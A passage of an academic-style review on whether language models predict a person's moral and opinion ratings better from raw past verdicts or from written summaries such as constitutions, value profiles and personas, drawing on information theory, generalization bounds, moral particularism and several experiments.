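All of this describes the best summary someone could write if they already knew how past and new verdicts are related across people. Tishby and colleagues assume this knowledge, but a researcher with a few dozen verdicts doesn't have it.

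### Why a summary might predict better than the verdicts it came from

Let T be a profile that the inducing model wrote only from a rater's past verdicts X. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Once the verdicts X are known, the profile T adds no information about the unseen judgments Y, so I(X;Y) = I(X,T;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T). The last term cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), and an ideal predictor never does better with the profile than with the verdicts. This holds even if the inducing model has a great deal of information about people in general, because an ideal predictor has it too. The inequality no longer applies if the model also receives something else about the rater, such as her comments or an interview.

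Real predictors aren't ideal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encryption. If the key to encrypt a message is public, somebody with unlimited computing power could recover the original text, so the encrypted and the plain message contain the same information in Shannon's sense. Yet only the plain one helps an ordinary reader predict anything. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors:

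I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach with X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without it. Sorensen and colleagues adapted this measure to raters by giving the predictor the case in both conditions. Processing X can increase this kind of information, as decrypting a message does.

The man in the earlier example judged six acts before the one with the car keys. If the applying model can only copy his verdict on the most similar earlier case, it copies "wrong" from the case of the secret told at dinner, because both cases involve a promise to a friend. His verdicts on the chase and the lunch show that he excuses lies and broken promises that protect someone, but a model that only copies can't combine two stories that look so different. If the inducing model writes "he puts safety first", the applying model might use that sentence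 to predict "acceptable".

Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully says that processing adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality is a theorem about ideal predictors, so it still holds when processing helps a weak one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that what a limited observer can learn from data also depends on the order of the data, which Shannon's theory doesn't account for. Order may matter for direct prediction too, since a prompt has to list a rater's verdicts in some order.

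A profile may predict better or worse than the verdicts it summarizes, because writing it loses details but also does some of the reasoning in advance. The advance reasoning should help most when a strong model writes the profile and a weak one applies it, and this benefit must disappear as the applying model approaches the ideal. In the experiments by Sorensen and colleagues, the loss outweighed the benefit, though profiles still kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings.

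In the definition by Xu and colleagues, a predictor can always ignore what it receives, so extra information never makes its predictions worse. A prompted language model may not be able to do that, and irrelevant verdicts might make its predictions worse. If a profile predicts better than the full list of verdicts, the reason may simply be that it leaves out some irrelevant ones.

### How many verdicts a constitution needs

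The risk of overfitting grows with the length of a constitution, and it can be quantified. By Hoeffding's inequality, if somebody chose a constitution before seeing any verdicts, the probability that its error on m random verdicts is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2mε²). But the inducing model writes the constitution after seeing the verdicts, and some of the constitutions it could have written would fit them by luck.

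The solution is to divide the permitted risk of failure, δ, among all possible constitutions in advance. One with a description of L bits gets the share δ·2^(−L). These shares add up to no more than δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the bound, which holds with probability at least 1−δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

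*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states the bound in this form, with L as the length of the shortest program that produces the model. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) draws the practical lesson that a learner can consider very complicated hypotheses as long as it favours simple ones. Here L counts only the length of the constitution. It excludes the billions of parameters in the model that applies the constitution, provided they were fixed before anyone looked at the verdicts. That exclusion would not be valid for a model that had already read the same Reddit threads during training.

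The table gives the added term for δ = 0.05, so the bound holds with 95% confidence. The first row is for three principles of 100 bits each. The second assumes that a researcher picks three principles from a list of 100 that existed before the verdicts, so the choice takes about 17 bits to describe. The last row assumes that the constitution is already fixed, as in a test on held-out verdicts.

| Constitution | m = 65 | m = 2,000 | m = 20,000 |
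|---|---|---|---|
| Three principles written from the verdicts | 1.27 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Three principles from an existing list of 100 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Fixed before seeing these verdicts | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions from 65 chat comparisons in one of their experiments, so 65 is a realistic number. At that size the bound in the first row is at least 1, which guarantees nothing because an error can't exceed 1. A constitution that gets 20% of its training verdicts wrong needs about 1,200 verdicts before the bound guarantees that it beats a coin toss. Few people will ever judge that many cases. Testing a constitution on held-out verdicts requires far fewer, since 65 are enough to show that the true error is at most 15 points above the measured one.

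The bound is a worst case, and the actual gap between training and test error can be much smaller, so a constitution with a bound above 1 may still not overfit. In the hate-speech experiments by Madras and colleagues, no prompt's test error exceeded its training error by more than six points. The bound also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't apply when a constitution extracted from a rater's verdicts on family quarrels is used to predict verdicts on medical dilemmas.

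Researchers have applied bounds of this kind to real prompts, though not for moral verdicts. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied text prompts that classify images and measured their length with a language model. They guaranteed an error of at most 32% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which was within six points of the actual test error. Madras and colleagues point out that such bounds guarantee nothing with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They reduced the measured length of relevant prompts by first giving the language model a text about the task, which makes those prompts more predictable. With 160 examples, they report a guaranteed error of at most 0.468 for a prompt whose actual test error was 0.11, although the formula they print gives a bound of about 0.61.

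Their prompts also illustrate how a longer question can fit the training examples better but do worse on the test. The 120-bit question about hate speech had a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%, while the 25-bit question had a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. The difference in test error could be due to chance, so this example is consistent with the theory but isn't strong evidence for it.

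### Whether moral judgment follows principles at all

The bound favours short constitutions, but it can't ensure that a short constitution fits, and some philosophers doubt that one could. Jonathan Dancy, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), defends particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. His main argument is that reasons are holistic, meaning that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if they stole the book from a library. The pleasure an act brings usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure a torturer takes in his work makes the torture worse.

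A principle can include its own exceptions, as in "Return what you borrowed unless the lender stole it". Holism alone doesn't rule this out, since a finite rule can make one feature's effect depend on another. The disagreement is about whether the exceptions ever end. Particularists expect each new clause to need further exceptions, such as for a lender who stole the book back from a thief. If they are right, the constitution would keep growing with the number of cases and never become much shorter than a list of the verdicts.

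Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that there must be a pattern to which acts are right, because people learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Whether an act is right depends on its other features, since two acts can't differ only in whether they are right. If right acts had no pattern in those features, learners would have nothing to pick up from the examples, and their agreement on new cases would be a mystery.

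This argument convinces me that a pattern exists, but I learn little from it about how long a description of the pattern would be. People recognize faces from a few examples without being able to write down how, and a particularist can claim that people recognize cruelty the same way. The pattern might be simple enough for a brain or a neural network to learn but far too long to describe in five sentences. In that case, direct prediction could work well while constitutions failed. The argument also concerns a shared moral vocabulary, so one rater's differences from everyone else could still be haphazard.

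Dancy's claim is about moral reasons, whereas prediction depends on how raters actually judge. A person might apply a crude rule in every case and be easy to predict, even if his judgments are often wrong on Dancy's view.

A third approach treats the number of principles as something to trade off. In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made central to moral philosophy, people adjust their judgments and their principles to each other until the two fit. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned this into a formal model in "Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise" (2021). A state of the model consists of a set of commitments C, which are the judgments a person currently accepts, and a theory T, which is a set of principles. They score it with a weighted sum:

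Z = α_A · A(C,T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C, C₀)

Account (A) measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity (S) is high when few principles have many implications. Faithfulness (F) measures how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones, C₀. The model alternates between choosing the best theory for the current commitments and the best commitments for the current theory, and it stops when neither changes.

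There is a trade-off between account and systematicity. One principle might account for eleven of the woman's fifteen training verdicts, while six might account for all fifteen. Which theory scores higher depends on the weights, which Beisbart, Betz and Brun treat as a choice. The description-length bound involves a similar trade-off between training error and length, but the amount of data determines the penalty for an extra principle, and that penalty falls as verdicts accumulate.

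The more important difference is that reflective equilibrium also allows the verdicts to change. A person who finds that one principle fits eleven of her verdicts may revise the other four, but someone predicting her verdicts can't revise them. If she has gone through this process herself, her later verdicts should be easier to compress than her earlier ones. Researchers could test this by asking her to judge comparable cases before and after.

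### What the accuracy curve could reveal

These views imply different relationships between the number of principles and accuracy on held-out verdicts. If a rater follows a few rules, accuracy should rise steeply with the first few principles and then level off close to the noise ceiling.

If particularism is right, the first principles should still help somewhat, because they can capture that lies and broken promises are usually wrong. Accuracy on new cases should then level off well below the noise ceiling, and adding exceptions would improve accuracy only on the training verdicts. Predicting directly from past verdicts might do better, since a model could compare the new case with old ones, much as Dancy thinks people do.

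Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument implies that some method should predict new verdicts well if given enough examples, at least where people share a moral vocabulary. It doesn't imply a steep curve for written principles. Under the model of reflective equilibrium, accuracy on the original verdicts should rise as systematicity falls. The model doesn't specify where accuracy on new verdicts should peak, though a rater who had revised her verdicts to fit her principles should have a steeper curve than before.

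A low curve would be weak evidence for particularism, because it could also result from a poor inducing model, an applying model that misapplies the principles, or too few verdicts. To rule these out, researchers could give the same models verdicts that follow a known rule and check whether the models recover it. If the models did, and the curve for human raters still flattened far below direct prediction, the evidence for particularism would be stronger.

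A high curve wouldn't refute particularists either. "Treat people fairly" takes very few bits, but only for a reader who already understands fairness, and the model applying it has to decide what counts as fair in each case. A particularist could say that the accurate predictions come from this judgment, and that the principle only identifies what to judge.

The choice of test cases also matters, because exceptions are rare by definition. On a set of ordinary quarrels, a simple rule could reach 90% accuracy while failing on every case that Dancy and his critics disagree about. Researchers would have to include enough cases in which a familiar reason stops counting or counts the other way, like the book stolen from a library, and report accuracy on those separately. Even perfect accuracy on those cases would not show whether the rater's verdicts are right.

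## Tests in which the true principle is known

When researchers generate judgments from principles they chose themselves, they can check both whether a model recovers those principles and how accurately it predicts the judgments. Two teams have done this with choices between chatbot replies. The ValuePrism dataset is closer to moral verdicts than those choices are, but a language model wrote its labels.

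### Cats, T-shirts and ice cream

Findeis and colleagues built three small datasets to test ICAI, each with three principles and ten pairs of texts per principle. The principles in the set they call orthogonal are to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. They assumed that neither people nor language models have strong views on these matters. In the aligned set, the preferred reply is the truthful, helpful or polite one. The third set reverses the aligned set's labels, so they go against the model's own preferences. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the texts, induced the principles and applied them. The table shows the share of labels matched, averaged over six runs where the results varied.

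| What makes the choice | Orthogonal | Aligned | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo without a constitution | 37.8% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with an ICAI constitution | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, with untested principles picked at random | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% |
| A reward model tuned on the same pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of these figures measures prediction of new judgments, because Findeis and colleagues tested each constitution on the same 30 pairs it came from. A high score means little in that setting, as the last row shows. The reward model, a neural network that scores replies, matched every label after training on the same labels. Findeis and colleagues warn that its score probably overstates how well it would do on new data. Setting some pairs aside wouldn't have helped much, because the pairs for each principle closely resemble one another. In all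 ten pairs about politeness, for example, the user asks "Can you help me?" and gets one friendly reply and one grudging reply.

These tests also require a judge to learn very little. Three yes-or-no facts, about pets, colours and ice cream, determine every label in the orthogonal set. A judge with fixed but arbitrary tastes has a 50% chance of getting at least two of them right, and so of matching at least 67% of the labels. An off-the-shelf reward model with no training on these pairs matched 73%. To match every label in the opposed set, a judge needs to learn only one thing, which is to always pick the reply it likes less.

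Still, the constitutions did convey some information about the labels. On the opposed set, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched none of the labels without a constitution and 84% with one, which its own preferences can't explain. The gain also depended on testing the candidate principles, since the model matched only 31% with untested ones. On the aligned set, a constitution could only lower the model's score, and it did so by eight points.

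Recovery was partial. A judge that has two of the three principles and guesses on the other ten pairs will match 83% of the labels on average, so means of 84% and 87% are possible without a complete constitution. The median constitution for the opposed set has five principles about unfriendly or unhelpful replies and none about false ones. The best one mentions falsehood, but one of its principles is to prefer incorrect details about the US capital, which wouldn't help with any other question.

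The stated principle in the orthogonal set is to prefer green to blue, but the best constitution has two principles in favour of blue and none in favour of green. That constitution matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would be nearly impossible if the ten labels about T-shirts favoured green. The labels almost certainly favoured blue, which would make the description of the dataset wrong. This shows an advantage of written principles, because nobody could have noticed the mistake by looking at the weights of the reward model.

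Findeis and colleagues also varied the length of the constitution. The model matched 52% of the labels with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Their results table assigns these figures to the opposed set, but the chart and the matching scores for five principles suggest they belong to the orthogonal set. Five principles did better than three even though three would have been enough, probably because some of ICAI's principles were duplicates or irrelevant.

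The score for one principle is lower than expected. A good principle settles ten of the thirty pairs, and guessing on the other twenty should bring the total to 67%, but no run exceeded 57%. GPT-3.5-Turbo was prompted to choose at random where the principle didn't apply, but it probably followed its own preferences, which disagreed with most of these labels. The same behavior would often go unnoticed in tests on moral judgments, because the model's own judgments are usually close to the common ones.

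### Five principles from a published constitution

Henneking and Beger set some judgments aside for testing. They took five principles from the paper in which the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method of training models with written rules. They sampled 150 pairs from Anthropic's data on harmless replies, kept the rejected reply from each pair, and had GPT-4o rewrite it to follow one of the principles. They treated the rewritten reply as the preferred one. Each principle had 20 training pairs and 10 test pairs.

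On the 50 test pairs, ICAI's constitution reached 92% accuracy, and the two modified versions that Henneking and Beger propose reached 94% and 93%. Each pair accounts for two points, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. All three did far better than an unrelated constitution about cats and dogs, which reached 62.5%.

It's less clear how much of the 92% came from the extracted principles. The comparison doesn't include a model given no constitution, which might do very well here, since GPT-4o had rewritten every preferred reply to be less harmful. The model beat chance even when it was given the constitution about pets and told to judge only by the rules. Henneking and Beger suspect that it tended to avoid choosing harmful replies. In that respect their data resemble the aligned set of Findeis and colleagues, on which the model needed no constitution. GPT-4o also wrote all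 the preferred replies and none of the rejected ones, so a principle about writing style might have identified the preferred replies too.

Henneking and Beger measured recovery separately from accuracy. A language model paired each extracted principle with a true one and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. ICAI's constitution scored 5.0, the two modified versions 5.0 and 5.4, and the unrelated constitution 2.2. But the true constitution scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so the scale is unreliable. If 5.8 is treated as the maximum, as Henneking and Beger recommend, all three extracted constitutions are fairly close to the true one. The version with the best recovery didn't have the best accuracy, but the gaps on both measures are too small to show that the measures diverge.

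Knowing the principles also made it possible to check the grouping step in the more ambitious version of the method, which gives the inducing model three similar pairs at a time. In the five best groups, at least two of the three pairs always came from the same principle. This check is impossible with real judgments, because nobody knows which principle lies behind each choice.

### Values as raters

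Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, built the ValuePrism dataset from 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi, an online demo that judges everyday acts. For each situation, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties and labelled each as supporting the act, opposing it, or either, depending on context. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the act and the friend's well-being supports it. Three annotators reviewed a tenth of the data and unanimously accepted 87% of the labels. But they were checking GPT-4's answers, and people who labelled the cases from scratch would probably agree with it less often.

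In the value-profile study by Sorensen and colleagues, each of these values, rights and duties serves as a "rater". The rater Honesty, for example, has a label for every situation in which GPT-4 listed honesty. The roughly 4,500 raters have an average of 44 labels each, and each rater's true profile is just the name of its value, right or duty. The applying model must predict whether the rater would call an act moral, immoral or dependent on context. The scores below are for held-out labels from raters that were not in the training data.

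| What the applying model has | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 59.2% | 0.852 |
| One of the rater's labels | 68.1% | 0.738 |
| Up to eight labels | 75.8% | 0.591 |
| Up to 32 labels | 77.9% | 0.547 |
| Profile written by the smaller Gemma 2 | 74.0% | 0.632 |
| Profile written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.3% | 0.566 |
| True profile | 80.1% | 0.493 |
| True profile and Gemini's profile | 80.3% | 0.491 |

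Gemini's profiles do almost as well as the labelled examples. The true profile lowers the loss by about 0.36, and Gemini's profile achieves 80% of that reduction, compared with 85% for up to 32 labels. Direct prediction from the labels therefore has most of the same shortfall. Its loss is 0.054 higher than with the true profile, and replacing the labels with Gemini's profile adds only another 0.019. For raters with long histories, Gemini could draw on more than 32 labels, so the comparison slightly favours the profiles. Adding Gemini's profile to the true one makes almost no difference, as expected if the true profile already contains everything relevant about the rater.

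The quality of the model that induced the profiles also mattered. Profiles from the smaller Gemma 2 did about as well as four labels, and Gemini's did better than eight labels. These models are all old now, and a current one might come closer to the true profile.

Small sets of shared profiles predicted poorly. When Sorensen and colleagues assigned every rater to one of eight profiles, accuracy was 65.8%, and with two profiles it was no better than with no information. Singling out one of 4,500 raters takes about 12 bits, but a choice among eight profiles provides only three. Sorensen and colleagues also used 100 individual profiles to predict how often two raters would agree about a situation. The predictions correlated with actual agreement but explained less than 20% of its variance, partly because a handful of labels per situation gives only a rough measure of agreement.

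These raters are much simpler than people. Each has only one principle, so principles never conflict. In the earlier case of the man who lies about a drunk friend's car keys, the honesty rater and the safety rater would give opposite labels, and the model wouldn't have to predict which consideration prevails. GPT-4 also listed a value only where it seemed relevant, so each rater judges only cases to which its principle applies, whereas a person who cares about honesty also has to judge cases in which nobody lies.

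The split may also make prediction easier, because it separates raters but not situations. The applying model could therefore train on the label for "safety" in one situation and later predict the label for "right to safety" in the same situation.

### Finding a rule and following it

The model applying the profile got 22.7% of the ValuePrism labels wrong with Gemini's profile and 19.9% wrong with the true one. Better wording of the principle could therefore remove only a small part of the error. The rest comes from mistakes in applying the principle and from inconsistencies in GPT-4's labels. Having GPT-4 label the same situations twice would show how much each contributes.

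The applying model did respond sensibly to the profiles' content. Sorensen and colleagues picked pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same situation. For refusing a vaccine, for example, a profile that stresses individual liberty made "moral" likely, and one that puts the collective good first made "immoral" likely. They then had Gemini guess which profile had produced which prediction, and it was right 92% of the time on ValuePrism, where chance is 50%. But these pairs were the most extreme contrasts among 100 profiles, so the test doesn't show that the applying model gets closer cases right.

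*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) gave language models five examples of a simple task, such as making nouns plural or sentences more formal, and had them write an instruction that explained the examples. It scored each instruction by whether a model could follow it on new inputs. Across 24 tasks, instructions by InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow directions, scored 43.6 on average, and instructions by people scored 66.4. Those by the original GPT-3 scored 6.5.

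InstructGPT applied every instruction, so its difficulties following them lowered the human score as well. In all but one task, at least four out of five people described the task correctly, yet the model still lost about a third of the possible points. When it received the five examples instead of an instruction, accuracy was 80% or higher on most tasks. This favours direct prediction, though the tasks don't involve morality and the model is long obsolete.

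Some of InstructGPT's instructions were nearly right. For plurals, it wrote an instruction to add an "s" to each word, which works for "cat" but not for "child". Honovich and colleagues also point out that examples can fit several rules. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the rule could be to pick words with a T or words of three letters. Five examples were usually enough to identify the rule in their tasks, but Honovich and colleagues expected more complex rules to need more examples.

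Linlu Qiu and colleagues showed more directly in "Phenomenal Yet Puzzling" (2023) that language models were good at proposing rules for a set of examples but often failed to apply their own rules correctly. The models did well when a symbolic program tested the proposed rules against the examples. This remedy doesn't work for moral principles, because no program can decide, for example, whether a half-truth counts as a lie. Another language model has to decide, and it may also be wrong.

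The synthetic tests suggest that not every failure with human raters comes from an inability to find principles. When a short principle produced the judgments, language models often found something close to it, and on ValuePrism their summaries predicted held-out labels nearly as well as the examples did. In these tests, however, researchers had supplied the principles. If a person's verdicts followed no principles, ICAI would still return a list of them, and a value profile would still seem to describe a person. A useful control would be to shuffle a real rater's verdicts among the cases, extract principles from the result, and check how much worse they predict than principles extracted from the true verdicts.

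## Experiments that give the same verdicts as examples or as a summary

Because nobody knows the true principles behind a real person's judgments, researchers can't check a summary against them. They can instead compare how well a model predicts the person's other ratings when given some ratings as examples and when given a written summary of those same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues ran this comparison on five datasets of human ratings, using value profiles as the summaries. None of the datasets contains moral verdicts on people's acts, though the ratings of hate speech and toxicity come close, because they record whether someone found words objectionable.

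| Dataset | What people rated | Options | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Opinion questions in the US | 2 to 6 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hate speech | Online comments | 2 | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 3 | 160 | 65,000 |
| Habermas | Opinion questions in the UK | 7 | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Pairs of chatbot replies | 2 | 1,400 | 8,000 |

As on ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 2 on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. To describe each rater, they set aside a random number of that rater's ratings, from two to all but two. The applying model then predicted the remaining ratings from some of these as examples, a value profile based on them, the rater's demographics, or no information about the rater. They prompted a model to write each profile as a list of general values or beliefs, and allowed it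 to speculate as long as the list was exhaustive.

### Measuring usable information

To measure the usable information in a profile, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the applying model on the same cases and ratings. The prompts for one copy include the rater's profile along with the case, while the prompts for the other include only the case. Both copies then predict the held-out ratings of the test raters, and the difference between their average log losses is the usable information. Measuring the information in demographics or examples requires training another copy with those in the prompt.

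On OpinionQA, the loss was 0.987 with only the question, 0.870 with a profile by Gemini and 0.829 with up to 32 examples. The profile therefore preserved

(0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829) = 0.117 / 0.158 = 74%

of the usable information in the examples. The denominator depends on what this particular model can extract from examples. A stronger applying model might extract more, and the same profile would then preserve a smaller share.

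The estimate can also be negative, because a fine-tuned model may learn a connection between a profile's wording and the ratings that holds for the training raters but not for new ones.

### Examples, profiles and demographics

The table gives accuracy and log loss for new raters. The predictor in the first row has only the overall frequency of each answer. The last row is for the largest number of examples, which was 32 for OpinionQA and hate speech, 16 for DICES, and 8 for the two small datasets.

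| What the predictor has | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES | Habermas | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequencies | 39.7%, 1.290 | 55.4%, 0.687 | 70.4%, 0.742 | 21.2%, 1.906 | 50.3%, 0.693 |
| The case | 52.0%, 0.987 | 70.5%, 0.569 | 71.8%, 0.668 | 24.8%, 1.838 | 56.6%, 0.684 |
| Case and demographics | 61.0%, 0.859 | 70.7%, 0.565 | 71.6%, 0.667 | 25.3%, 1.822 | 58.6%, 0.679 |
| Case and profile by Gemma 2 9B | 57.5%, 0.918 | 71.3%, 0.554 | 71.5%, 0.683 | 26.7%, 1.819 | 60.8%, 0.672 |
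| Case and profile by Gemma 2 27B | 61.1%, 0.866 | 72.3%, 0.543 | 69.9%, 0.706 | 26.2%, 1.815 | 61.3%, 0.667 |
| Case and profile by Gemini | 60.3%, 0.870 | 74.8%, 0.509 | 75.7%, 0.594 | 25.8%, 1.817 | 60.4%, 0.665 |
| Case and examples | 62.3%, 0.829 | 76.3%, 0.489 | 77.0%, 0.563 | 27.9%, 1.797 | 58.0%, 0.676 |

Examples predicted best on three large datasets. Gemini's profiles preserved 74% of the examples' usable information on OpinionQA, 76% on hate speech and 71% on DICES. The figure was 94% on ValuePrism, the study's fourth large dataset, which has machine-written labels.

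As on ValuePrism, the comparison favours the profiles, because they could be based on more ratings than the applying model received as examples. DICES raters judged about 400 conversations each, so an average profile there was based on about 200 ratings, but it still predicted worse than 16 examples did. It did slightly better than four examples and worse than eight, and the same was true on hate speech. On OpinionQA, the profile had the same loss as eight examples.

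The gap on DICES likely arises partly because raters differ a lot in how readily they call anything toxic. Sixteen examples show roughly how often a rater does so, while a profile may only include a phrase like "high tolerance for offensive language". If so, adding the rater's share of "toxic" ratings to the profile should narrow the gap. Moral verdicts could have the same problem, since some people condemn many more acts than others.

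Demographics barely helped predict ratings of hate speech and toxicity. All 18 demographic variables together raised accuracy on hate speech by 0.2 points and lowered it on DICES by the same amount. But demographics predicted political opinions in OpinionQA slightly better than Gemini's profile did. Most of that benefit came from political ideology and party, which are close to opinions themselves. Ideology alone lowered the loss by 0.091, while sex, race, education, income, region and marital status each lowered it by 0.004 or less. A profile and demographics together gave the same loss as 32 examples, so each contained information that the other lacked.

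The quality of the inducing model mattered most on DICES. Profiles written by either size of Gemma 2 made predictions there worse than no information at all, and the larger Gemma 2's profiles made them worse than the smaller one's did. Length may partly explain this, because 200 conversations probably exceed the roughly 8,000 tokens Gemma 2 can process at once. The training half also contained only 80 raters, so the applying model had few profiles from which to learn which statements matter. On OpinionQA, however, the larger Gemma 2's profiles predicted as well as Gemini's.

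The two small datasets provide very little evidence on whether profiles can replace examples. On Habermas, Gemini's profiles preserved 52% of the information in the examples, but accuracy was between 24% and 28% in every condition. On PRISM, the profiles preserved 220%, which means they predicted better than the examples they summarized. However, the examples lowered the loss by only 0.009, so even a tiny gain would give a large percentage, and the confidence intervals for profiles and examples overlap. PRISM raters had fewer than six choices each on average, so most profiles summarized only two to four of them.

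### What 70% of the usable information is worth

The share of usable information a profile preserves differs from the share of ratings it predicts correctly. On hate speech the two happened to be close, at 76% and 74.8%. On Habermas, a profile that preserved 52% of the information predicted only 25.8% of ratings correctly.

The percentage is a share of the modest improvement that examples bring. For hate speech, the model was already 70.5% accurate when given only the comment. Examples added 5.8 points and Gemini's profile added 4.3. On DICES, examples added 5.2 points and the profile added 3.9. The largest gains were on OpinionQA, where examples added 10.3 points and the profile added 8.3.

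The results are similar when measured by log loss. A loss of 0.987 means that the model assigned the person's actual answer a probability of 37% on average (geometric mean). The profile raises this to 42% and the examples to 44%. On each of the three large datasets, the profile reduces the loss with the case alone by only 11% or 12%, and the examples reduce it by 14% to 16%.

Sorensen and colleagues call the loss that remains after adding a profile "aleatoric", meaning it comes from randomness that knowing the rater's values can't remove. This overstates the randomness, because examples lower the loss further in their own results, and an ideal profile might lower it even more. Comparing these scores with a noise ceiling would require repeated ratings by the same people.

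### What fine-tuning adds

During fine-tuning, the applying model learns some things from other raters that are specific to individual questions. OpinionQA has only 77 questions, which thousands of training raters answered, so the model could learn how Americans answered each one and which answers tend to go together. DICES raters also judged a shared set of conversations. Both datasets test predictions for new people on cases the model saw in training, which was also the easier condition in the Reddit study by Plepi and colleagues.

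Familiar questions probably favour examples over profiles. If the model has learned how people's answers to question 12 relate to their answers to question 40, it can use a person's exact answer to question 12 when given examples, but a profile would replace that answer with a general statement. The hate-speech data are a better guide to new cases because they contain only about two ratings per comment. Examples still predicted better than profiles there, so familiarity can't be the only reason for their advantage.

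Sorensen and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained on the dataset in question. The fine-tuned models had the best accuracy and loss. Among the untrained ones, a version of Gemma 2 tuned to follow instructions was more accurate than the base version on five of the six datasets, but the base version had a lower loss on four because it was less overconfident. The researchers also averaged the weights of models fine-tuned on the other five datasets. The averaged model matched or improved on the base model's loss on every dataset, so part of the skill carries over to new kinds of ratings.

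Fine-tuning mainly improved calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the ratings to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. The fine-tuned models came close to this with profiles and with the other kinds of information, so the differences in loss are unlikely to come from overconfidence in one condition. A user could also take a probability of 55% to mean that the rater might well choose either answer.

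During training, the applying model might have learned to treat a profile as a code, for instance by associating longer lists with stricter raters, rather than using what the sentences mean. To check this, Sorensen and colleagues repeated the test in which Gemini matches profiles to predictions. Gemini matched them correctly 80% of the time on PRISM, 90% on Habermas and between 95% and 96% on the three large datasets. The profiles therefore mostly changed predictions in the direction their words suggest, at least for the most extreme contrasts. But Gemini also wrote the profiles, and nobody asked people to do the matching.

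### Examples and personas for chat preferences

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared written summaries with examples for predicting people's choices between chatbot replies. They used data from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users, keeping only pairs of replies on which five automated judges disagreed strongly, so these choices are harder to predict than ordinary chat preferences.

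In their method, a model first guesses which reply a user preferred and explains why, without any information about the user. The method discards wrong guesses and keeps the set of explanations that best helps predict some of the user's other choices. From these, the model writes a persona, which is much like a value profile. The full method also uses the persona to find the most informative past choices and puts them in the prompt with it. Ryan and colleagues also tested the persona alone and selected examples alone. The table shows accuracy on held-out choices for three sizes of the Llama model, with no fine-tuning.

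| Dataset and model | Nothing | Persona | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 3B | 54.2% | 50.9% | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, 8B | 53.7% | 57.4% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, 70B | 56.7% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| PRISM, 3B | 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| PRISM, 8B | 52.8% | 53.7% | 54.9% | 53.3% |
| PRISM, 70B | 54.4% | 53.8% | 57.8% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about four points for Chatbot Arena and a little over one for PRISM, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The clearest result is for the largest model, where examples beat personas by eight points on Chatbot Arena and by four on PRISM. Its personas worked no better than giving it no information about the user. Personas beat examples only with the 8B model on Chatbot Arena, by two points. When that model wrote its personas with a prompt that the 70B model had optimized, accuracy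 rose to 59.2%, but this is still within the margin of error.

The examples in this study came with the model's explanations of why the user had made each choice, and the method had selected them for how well they predicted other choices. Part of their advantage may therefore come from the selection or from the explanations, which partly serve as a summary.

Many of the personas were also too generic to help much in predicting any one user. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each persona matched its user's statement. For the 70B model, 56% of the personas matched, but between 46% and 47% matched when they were paired with statements by random users.

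For chat preferences, learning what people in general like was more useful than learning about the individual. A reward model fine-tuned on many other users' choices, with no information about the individual, reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM at the largest size, both well above the best results with examples. Adding personas changed the reward models' accuracy by about one point at most.

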